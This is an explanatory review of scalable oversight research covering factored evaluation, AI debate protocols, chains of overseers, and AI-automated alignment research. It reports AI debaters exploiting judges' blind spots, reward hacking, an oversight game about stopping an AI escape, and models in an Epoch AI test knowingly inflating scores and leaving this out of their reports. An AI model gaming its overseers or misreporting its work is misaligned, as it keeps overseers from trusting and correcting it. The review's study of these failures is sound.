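|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Argument in steps | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The judges of separate steps accepted 10 true claims and only 1 false one. This pattern is useful if accepting a falsehood is much worse than rejecting a truth, and it shows that people can sometimes catch a false claim without seeing the whole text. But the judges also rejected 14 true claims, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

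Requiring every step to pass is likely to produce many rejections. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges had accepted each sound step independently with 80% probability, they would have accepted about 39% of sound arguments.

The results also depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. Under the best rule, a step failed if roughly its lowest estimate was below 23%. When Ought instead required the middle estimate to be at least 75%, the judges were right about only 55% of claims. Ought chose the better rule after seeing the data, so the 69% is probably too high. Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments of one to five steps, because judges disagreed so widely about the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average above 50% even when the claim was false.

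### What the judges could not see

Ought then examined individual mistakes. Under a rule between these two, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the quoted parts of his review, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to fit. The full review showed that one of them had finished college and that Ebert was mocking their immaturity. But each side could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence that the activists were adults was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000.

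If *q* is the quotation, *t* the whole review and *S* the claim, Ought describes such cases as ones where

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge who sees only *q* should think the claim more likely true than false, even though a judge who sees everything should think it almost certainly false. The first judge makes no mistake by accepting the claim, just as the colleague in the kidney example made none by saying that the dose was below the usual limit.

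In another case, the judges should have noticed a gap in the argument. The claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban. The smaller claims were that he stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them linked his excitement to the politics, and in fact he was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out. The judges overlooked a lack of evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

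Missing context also made some true claims hard to defend. In one review, Ebert praised a film by describing scene after scene of ordinary people being treated badly until they snap. The whole paragraph showed that he liked the film, but no short quotation did. Ought found that six of the twelve true claims the judges rejected involved indirect evidence of this kind. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, so missing context does not explain every failure.

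Larger trees might help by leaving room to explain such details, as Ought expected. Its experiments left this unsettled because two-level arguments did not do clearly better than one-level ones, and some judges in the two-level version also saw more text. Ought's staff had also written the claims to suit short arguments, so people might find ordinary questions harder to divide.

### How one person divides a task

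A later controlled experiment studied how people divide tasks when no context is lost between them. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) asked participants to find routes through a network whose on-screen layout hid its structure, and to report which subgoals they used. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included the 806 who had found reasonably efficient routes. The study concluded that people choose subgoals by weighing the quality of the resulting solution against the mental effort of planning.

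The participants improved quickly with practice. Between the first and second halves of training, their average route on the longer problems went from 36% to 20% longer than necessary, and they looked at the map for a third as long. This supports the idea that people need to know a problem before they can handle it well in parts. But each person both chose the subgoals and carried them out, so nobody had to explain anything to anyone else. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much worse they would have done as a team of strangers with a few minutes each.

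### From small groups to very large hierarchies

The researcher who defended large hierarchies did not expect a small group of people to solve very hard problems in this way without other methods, such as reusing earlier answers or having software do some of the dividing. The researcher thinks Ought chose demanding tasks because success would have supported a case for safety, while failure would not have ruled the idea out. Wentworth thinks the failures were predictable from everyday experience of companies. The relay results fit both views, since inexperienced players with ten minutes each had little chance to work out how to collaborate well.

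Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence about a large hierarchy. The film study's two-level arguments had 207 steps. If the judges had lost nothing important in any of them, an observer could be 95% confident only that the chance of losing something important was below about 1.4% per step. A hierarchy of 121 members has 120 links between people. If each link failed independently 1.4% of the time, and any failure made the top answer wrong, that answer would be wrong about 82% of the time. To keep that figure below 10%, no more than about one link in 1,100 could fail, and testing for such a low rate would take thousands of examples.

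The trials are more informative about how context gets lost. Ten minutes was too short to find a mistake that depended on both a problem and its code, and 200 characters were too few to show that some activists were adults. A larger hierarchy would have the same difficulties wherever its members worked under similar limits, although it could assign more people to look for them.

Ought did not run the larger studies it had hoped for. Owain Evans announced the film results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). A reader later asked whether these were the last results and what that implied for the whole approach, but received no reply there. Ought had stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and begun building Elicit, a forecasting tool that later became an AI research assistant. According to Wentworth, Christiano had told him in 2019 that he would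 go back to more basic research if the experiments failed, and by 2022 Christiano had largely done so.

In August 2022, Ought explained that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have worked. It hoped that Elicit, a product with real users, would make the choice easier. Elicit still divided questions, but into parts that researchers already knew how to separate. For example, it could split the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind into whether the participants knew which treatment they had received, whether the researchers knew, and which paragraphs mentioned a placebo.

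## Debate: when AI systems choose which human judgements count

In Ought's film study, somebody had to judge every step of every argument. Debate needs far fewer human judgements, because two AI systems with opposite aims look for the one step that most needs judging.

### One path through the hierarchy

One AI system, the defender, claims that the drug trial is safe, and another, the challenger, opposes it. The defender divides its claim into parts, and the challenger disputes one of them, such as the claim that the dose is low enough. The defender then divides that part, and they continue until they disagree about a single figure in the rat table. A person reads the table, and the system that was right about that figure wins the whole debate.

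Thirteen people shared this work in the hierarchy, but in the debate only one person has to read one number, and nobody checks the rest of the argument. Leaving the rest unchecked is reasonable if the challenger can always find a false part when there is one, because it would have disputed that part instead of the number.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read. In one version of debate, the defender writes down the yes-or-no result of every step in a calculation, and the challenger points to one step that does not follow from the two results it uses. For a calculation with *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* binary digits to learn which step is in dispute, and three more for its result and the two results it depends on. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 23 digits. The proof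 assumes that the debaters can compute anything and that the judge never makes a mistake.

### Fewer judgements, each with more weight

In the hierarchy of 121 members, where each errs 1% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the top answer is wrong 70% of the time. If two perfect debaters argued over the same question and one person settled the final dispute, the result would be wrong only 1% of the time, provided that people's mistakes were random. Voting could lower that rate further, and since only the disputed question would need a vote, the hospital could use five people instead of 601.

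Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate, because the result depends on one judgement and the debaters choose which one. Suppose a true claim depends on all 81 leaf questions in that hierarchy, and people consistently get 1% of such questions wrong. A challenger that doesn't know where people go wrong will win 1% of the time, but one that does know will win whenever people are wrong about at least one leaf, which happens 56% of the time. Asking more people does not help, because they share the mistake.

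A defender with a false claim can exploit the same weakness. It chooses how to divide the claim, so it can make the result depend on a question that people will wrongly answer in its favour. For example, it might justify a dangerous dose by saying that people break down the drug as rats do, which every reviewer in the hospital mistakenly believes. Neither system has to plan this. If training rewards debaters for winning, it will reinforce any habit that leads to questions people get wrong.

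### Letting the challenger overrule some answers

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate method, proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *c* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Under his rule, the challenger marks at most a fraction *c* of the questions and may replace people's answers to them with its own. This protects against false claims because the challenger can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. A false claim then loses, as it would with a perfect judge.

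However, the challenger can also mark questions that people answer correctly, so some true claims lose. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that still holds under every set of errors of the permitted size.

Suppose the challenger in a debate may overrule the answers to 5% of the 81 leaf questions, or four answers. A claim that needs all 81 answers to be right will always lose, because overruling one is enough. But suppose each leaf asks whether a particular study supports a drug, and the defender claims that most of the studies do. If 54 of the 81 support it, the challenger would have to overrule 14 answers to remove the majority, so the claim survives.

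The challenger has to commit to its set in advance, or it could overrule any answer that was about to make it lose the debate. A full list of marked questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger, which he calls Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether it belongs to the set, then resets Cliff to its saved state so that its later answers cannot depend on earlier ones. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether the set is too large.

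Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving did not know how to let Cliff decide gradually, because different parts of an argument can lead to the same question. He was also unsure how well the rule would work for debaters with limited computing power, which could choose only sets that are easy to describe.

### Which questions to count

Anyone applying the rule also has to specify what *c* is a fraction of. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those trained debaters bring to them.

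Suppose reviewers could be asked any of a million questions about drug trials and would get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. All 10,000 concern drugs that people break down differently from rats. If the debaters learn that disputes about these drugs are the easiest to win, every debate may end with one of those 10,000 questions, and the reviewers would then be wrong about 100% of the questions they receive.

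The right to overrule does not solve this. If the rule counts ordinary questions, the challenger can mark all 10,000 and overrule the judge in every debate, so true claims lose along with false ones. If it counts the questions the debaters select, the challenger can overrule only 1% of the judge's answers, although all of them are wrong. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe.

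Developers can observe which questions the debaters select after training, even though they may not know the full range of ordinary questions. But further training can change what the debaters select, so a measured error rate may soon be out of date.

One reader asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions whose right answers nobody knows. One of Irving's two replies was that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers, which developers can compare with ordinary reviewers' answers. Even then, reviewers would have to answer about 300 questions without a mistake for developers to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, and the comparison would miss any mistake that the better team also made.

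Irving's other answer was to set the fraction by trial and error. Developers would raise it until debate stopped producing useful work, for example in AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. This gives about as much protection as is possible while keeping debate useful, which may be less than safety requires. Irving said that the option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to have to choose many safety settings this way.

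It is also unclear which arguments would survive. A reader imagined replacing the human judge with a machine that can always correctly determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debaters argue about one program, but the rule counts all possible programs equally, so the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the total and the challenger can overrule all of them. The defender then loses unless it can prove its case without the machine. This assumes that the challenger chooses which answers to overrule after hearing the question, as it does in the version with Cliff.

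The example with 81 leaves avoids this problem by counting only the questions in a single debate. But this works only if people are wrong about at most 5% of the questions in every debate, which is much harder to believe than an average of 5% over all questions. Counting a wider range of questions makes the assumption more plausible but gives the challenger too much power.

### Errors that neither side can find

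Debate can fail even with a perfect judge if the challenger cannot find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. This difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem, had already appeared in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose both debaters have run this test, but the defender still claims that the number is prime. The defender splits all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. The challenger must pick a range that does, then a part of that range, and so on until a person can check a single division. If the number is the product of two very large primes, no known method can find either of them in a reasonable time,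 so the challenger cannot point to the false step even though the test shows that there is one.

If one leaf out of 81 is false and the challenger has to pick at random, it finds the false one about 1.2% of the time. The defender wins the other debates with a claim that both systems identify as false. The judge cannot side with the challenger just for claiming that there is a mistake somewhere, because it could claim that about any long argument, including a sound one.

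An earlier method avoided the problem by making the defender write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of code works. This requirement gives up much of debate's advantage, which is that nobody has to write out the undisputed parts.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the challenger the easier job of estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, without having to find the mistake. Code reviewers do something similar when they cannot find a bug but can say where one is likely, and ask for more tests.

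The defender, now called the prover, divides its claim into parts, and the challenger, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The systems repeat this process on that part until a person can judge what is left. If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error; otherwise it loses points. Only the last round has a human answer to compare with, so in earlier rounds the test is whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts agree with the one it gave for the whole.

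Suppose one of five parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each part a 20% chance of being that one. The whole claim must then be false, because it needs all five. Whichever part the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick when it divides that part, the estimator will be off by only about 4 points. A prover therefore gains little from a mistake that it cannot locate.

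When a claim is false, the estimator can win on average over many questions with computation comparable to the prover's. However, the computation the proof allows for grows exponentially with the number of parts, so the prover can divide each claim into only a few parts.

True claims are harder to protect, because the estimator can attack one by giving slightly low probabilities to many parts at once. An honest prover is sure to come out ahead only if it knows the right answer to every part and its argument is stable. Stability limits how much small errors in the parts can affect the whole. If each part's answer is wrong with probability at most *e*, then the answer they support must be wrong with probability at most

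*ρ*·*e*

however the mistakes in different parts are related. The number *ρ* is a worst-case version of *b*·*s* in a consulting hierarchy, which is the factor by which small errors grow from one level to the next. After *d* levels, they can grow by a factor of up to *ρ*^*d*. If a claim needs every one of its *b* parts to be true, *ρ* equals *b*, just as *b*·*s* does when *s* is 1.

Arguments that draw on plenty of evidence have a much lower *ρ*. Suppose a prover claims that most of 99 studies show a drug works, and says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Someone who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 4. If the prover says only 50 studies support the drug, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and *ρ* is 50.

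An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use stability in a simpler way. The challenger can either dispute one part of the argument or try to show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the challenger shows this, the defender loses immediately. If the argument is not too sensitive, a challenger that picks parts at random with suitable probabilities has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a false one at each level. With *ρ* at 4 and four levels, it will reach a false leaf in at least one debate in 256 on average. If each claim had 99 parts, a search of the whole argument would cover about 96 million leaves. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee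 for prover–estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better than *ρ*^*d* if it uses people only as a source of answers. Such methods therefore still cannot handle long arguments in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a dispute and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

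Neither method deals with systematic human error, because both treat the person's final answer as correct. Like Irving's rule, both favour claims with many independent supports. They do so because debaters may fail to find a mistake, whereas Irving's rule does so because the judge may fail to recognise one.

AI systems may also not learn to debate as the theory assumes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger AI models judging the final claims. The method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that conveyed no useful information. They argue that step-by-step training may not produce honesty even when the rules reward it in theory. But their models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading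 systems, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had more success with a different form of debate. It used mathematics problems with known answers and an AI model as judge. A model trained alone learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problems correctly, and training with debate reduced this.

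### Judges who already expect an answer

A human judge may know or guess which answer a powerful AI favours. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects people's judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually, but not always, right. The chatbot answered three of the four questions correctly. Half the participants first read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

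Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading both sides made no significant difference overall, with 73% right against 69%, but it helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which matter most for oversight.

The second study gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, although experts thought that only about 40% of these were likely to help. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Ten others did the research without any AI help and were also right 73% of the time. Two of those ten did better than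 all 106 freelancers.

Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This still happened when later participants received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often found support for one of GPT-4's claims and took it as support for the whole answer.

The same bias could affect a judge who never sees the AI's answer. Someone deciding whether a very capable system is trustworthy will probably assume the system would say it is, and may favour that answer before the debate begins.

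### Debates in front of human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already held strong views. They selected 68 people from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, the judges heard and questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, they heard only one copy, which argued for the right answer about half the time.

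*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and each judge took part in only one session.

The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the arguments.

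| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | One adviser, before | One adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy in all three groups, but among the sceptics its advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance. Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser. When a single adviser argued against a right answer, judges gave it up about half the time.

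The comparison favours debate, because these advisers argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. An AI that gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct is harder to outperform. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would by simply consulting a leading AI of that kind.

Many judges were still wrong after a debate, including 42% of those in Carro and colleagues' basic version. In another version, people also discussed the debate afterwards, but this did not improve accuracy. The judges' own confidence helped to identify the better answers. Across both versions, 61% of judgements were right, compared with 74% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Group votes that gave more weight to confident members were right 65% of the time.

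AI judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

These human judges heard a few rounds of argument about a whole claim; none settled a dispute that the debaters had narrowed to one small question. Their accuracy therefore does not show how often people would be wrong about the leaf questions that the theories rely on. The researchers had not trained the debaters to win against these judges. They also assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the debaters could not search for the claims that people were most likely to misjudge.

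Carro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained debaters to win, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The training made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

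## Chains of overseers and human review of AI research

In a debate, a person judges one small question directly. People can also be much further from the work they are meant to control. They might oversee a modest AI, which oversees a stronger one, and so on up to a system that no person could supervise. Or AI systems might do long research projects and people would review the results.

### How a chain of overseers works

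Suppose the hospital wants a very capable AI to design its drug trials, but its staff can judge only a much weaker one. They could make sure the weaker AI is trustworthy, use it to examine a somewhat stronger one, and then use that one to examine the AI they want. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

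They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that is trying to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If the stronger AI's rating at the game is *x* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(*x*/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 behind.

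Skill at one of these games is not the same as general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that as general ability increases, skill stays flat until a player can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is cleverer than the other. A game may also favour one side, so that an overseer usually beats an opponent of equal general ability.

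In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let *a* be the overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent, and let the final AI be *g* points more able than the first overseer. If the chain has *n* equal steps, each overseer faces an AI that is *g*/*n* points more able than itself. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

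[1/(1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*

The table shows the result when *a* is 400 and *g* is 800.

| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps work best here. Adding steps makes each one smaller, which helps a lot at first, but no overseer can win more than 91% of the time, its success rate against an equally able opponent. Beyond four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the small improvement at each step.

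No simple formula gives the best number of steps, so Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success for every number from 1 to 20 and chose the number with the highest chance. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of *g*. When the overseer has no advantage, even a tiny step has no better than a 50% chance of success and adding steps lowers the chain's chance further, so a chain can only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

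### How overseers did in four games

Engels and colleagues estimated real ratings by having up to 14 language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the second game, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In the third, an overseer tries to spot a fault that another model has planted in a computer program. In the fourth, an overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

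They then calculated how often the best chain would succeed if the final AI were 400 points more able than the first overseer. The rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with planted faults and 9.4% in the escape story. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. All four rates fall as the gap in ability widens.

More encouragingly, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in every game except the one with planted faults. In debate and the escape story, more capable opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest choosing forms of oversight where the overseer has an advantage when both sides are equally capable, and where that advantage grows as both improve.

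The percentages deserve little weight. The general ratings of the 14 models covered a range of only 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any the researchers measured. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and they were hostile only because they were instructed to be. No people played, so the results do not show how well a person would do as the first overseer, on whom the rest of the chain depends.

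The calculation also assumes that an AI that passes one step is a fully trustworthy overseer at the next, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink. Aksu's rule for stages that must all succeed gives the four-step chain in the table a success rate between 4% and 76%, depending on how the failures are related.

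Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. A chain that works 90% of the time has less than an even chance of working seven times in a row.

### Using AI research to decide which AI to trust

At each step of a chain, somebody has to decide whether the next AI is trustworthy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Irving and three colleagues at UK AISI, examines a plan to base that decision on research done largely by AI. Developers start with a system they have confirmed is not scheming, where scheming means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. This system and human researchers study how to make the next one safe. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers put the new system to work, and it helps assess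 its successor.

The plan would fail if the first system were secretly sabotaging the research, or if nobody could find a way to make the next one safe. The UK AISI researchers set both possibilities aside and focus on research that has not been sabotaged and looks convincing but is wrong.

Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. Experts disagree about these judgements, and they may all be biased in the same direction.

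In the early stages, people would make most of these judgements and AI systems would run the experiments. Even then, an AI that tests another AI for bad behaviour would have to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the results. Later, AI systems would also invent the safety metrics that other research tries to improve, and a flaw in one metric would affect all the work that relied on it. By then, people would oversee the research much as a funding body does, by reading reports from the projects it pays for.

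### How correct studies can give false assurance

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct. Suppose researchers run ten studies to test whether a new AI is dangerous, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. A safe AI would pass all of them. If the theory is right, a dangerous AI has an independent 20% chance of passing each study, but if the theory is wrong, it passes all ten.

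The researchers think there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong. A dangerous AI therefore passes any single study with probability

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24

and each report correctly states this figure. The reviewers initially think that the AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe. The table shows how likely they should think it is to be dangerous after it passes some of the studies.

| Studies passed | If reviewers treat them as independent | If reviewers allow for the shared theory |
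|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 4.8% |

After ten studies, a reviewer who treats them as independent will estimate the chance that the AI is dangerous at about one in 1.6 million, when it is actually one in 21, or 4.8%. Checking the reports one at a time would not expose the mistake, because every report is correct. Another ninety studies of the same kind would leave the chance at 4.8%, just as adding voters does not correct an error they all share. One study that does not rely on the theory would reduce it to 1.2%, if a dangerous AI had the same 24% chance of passing it.

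This example is easy to correct because the reviewers know which theory the studies share and how doubtful it is. The UK AISI researchers expect some connections of this kind to be unknown in practice. Studies may share methods as well as theories, the AI systems that carry them out may share training data, and human reviewers may share biases.

Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal the problem either. Suppose three studies would each miss a dangerous AI half the time, and any two of them would both miss it a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. If the third study misses it whenever the first two agree, whether they both miss it or both catch it, then all three will miss it a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent studies would.

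Reviewers could rely on a few key studies instead of hundreds, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them, which might be an AI. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, existing versions of debate and iterated amplification do not solve the problem, because they assume a straightforward way to combine the answers to smaller questions. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they are related. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network would help in the example above only if somebody thought to include the theory.

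### What training for approval does to errors

The individual studies may also contain mistakes, and training an AI to produce work that reviewers approve of affects which mistakes remain. Suppose an AI's reports contain ten obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. On average, the reviewers catch ten of the twenty.

Now suppose that training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. One obvious mistake and nine subtle ones remain. The reviewers will catch 1.8 of these on average and miss 8.2. The number of mistakes they catch has fallen by 82%, so the AI seems far more reliable, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%.

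The result could be worse if training also taught the AI to make its remaining mistakes more convincing. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for. The UK AISI researchers give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

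### Mistakes in AI research so far

The research organisation Epoch AI tested how far people can rely on an AI's account of its own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent an AI training method, aiming to match one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

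Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical experiments, so that chance alone would eventually produce a higher score. Even if a method has no effect, the best of ten attempts will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

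The reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that they did little or came from earlier work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably been trained on the original paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but its report did not give the source of the idea. Owen and Bye note that the problem with the first two reports was what they left out, since nothing in them was directly untrue. They conclude that a person would need to check all of an AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of having an AI do it.

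Another experiment had unusually well-prepared reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote those papers then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, R&D World reported, and the reviewers criticised weak experiments and unsupported conclusions. Most reviewers have not recently worked on the same question themselves, so they might have noticed fewer problems.

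AI agents need less help than they used to, at least with well-defined tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. But people may still need to check work that agents finish alone. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes projects in which agents quickly completed well-defined tasks but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

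People are not especially good at this kind of review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientists reviewed papers that contained known errors. In one, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and more than two-thirds of them missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

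### How AI could help reviewers

AI reviewers can already find many errors that people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they often caught different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The omission of the repeated experiments made Sol's report misleading in the same way.

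AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system for astrophysics papers found 71% of the inserted errors, and the best for machine learning papers found 81%. Two other systems, both designed to review machine learning papers, found less than 3% in either field.

Litvak did not measure how often the systems objected to something that was correct. A hospital or an AI company would need to know this too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that remain after training has removed the ones reviewers notice.

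People and AI reviewers seem to have different strengths. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 data analysis projects. The agents found technical errors and invalid methods that people often overlooked, while people were better at interpreting statistics and at criticism that required subject knowledge. If a person catches 30% of errors, an AI catches 70%, and they miss errors independently, together they would catch 79%. However, safety assessments depend heavily on interpretation, where the AI reviewers were weakest.

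Reviewers may also do better if they can see both an AI's final report and how it reached its results. Epoch AI's researchers had records of the models' reasoning, so they could tell that the models had knowingly inflated their scores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent reviewer who looked for such evidence might have caught many of these errors. But the records are long, so people would probably need AI help to read them.

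### Why repeated testing may not be enough

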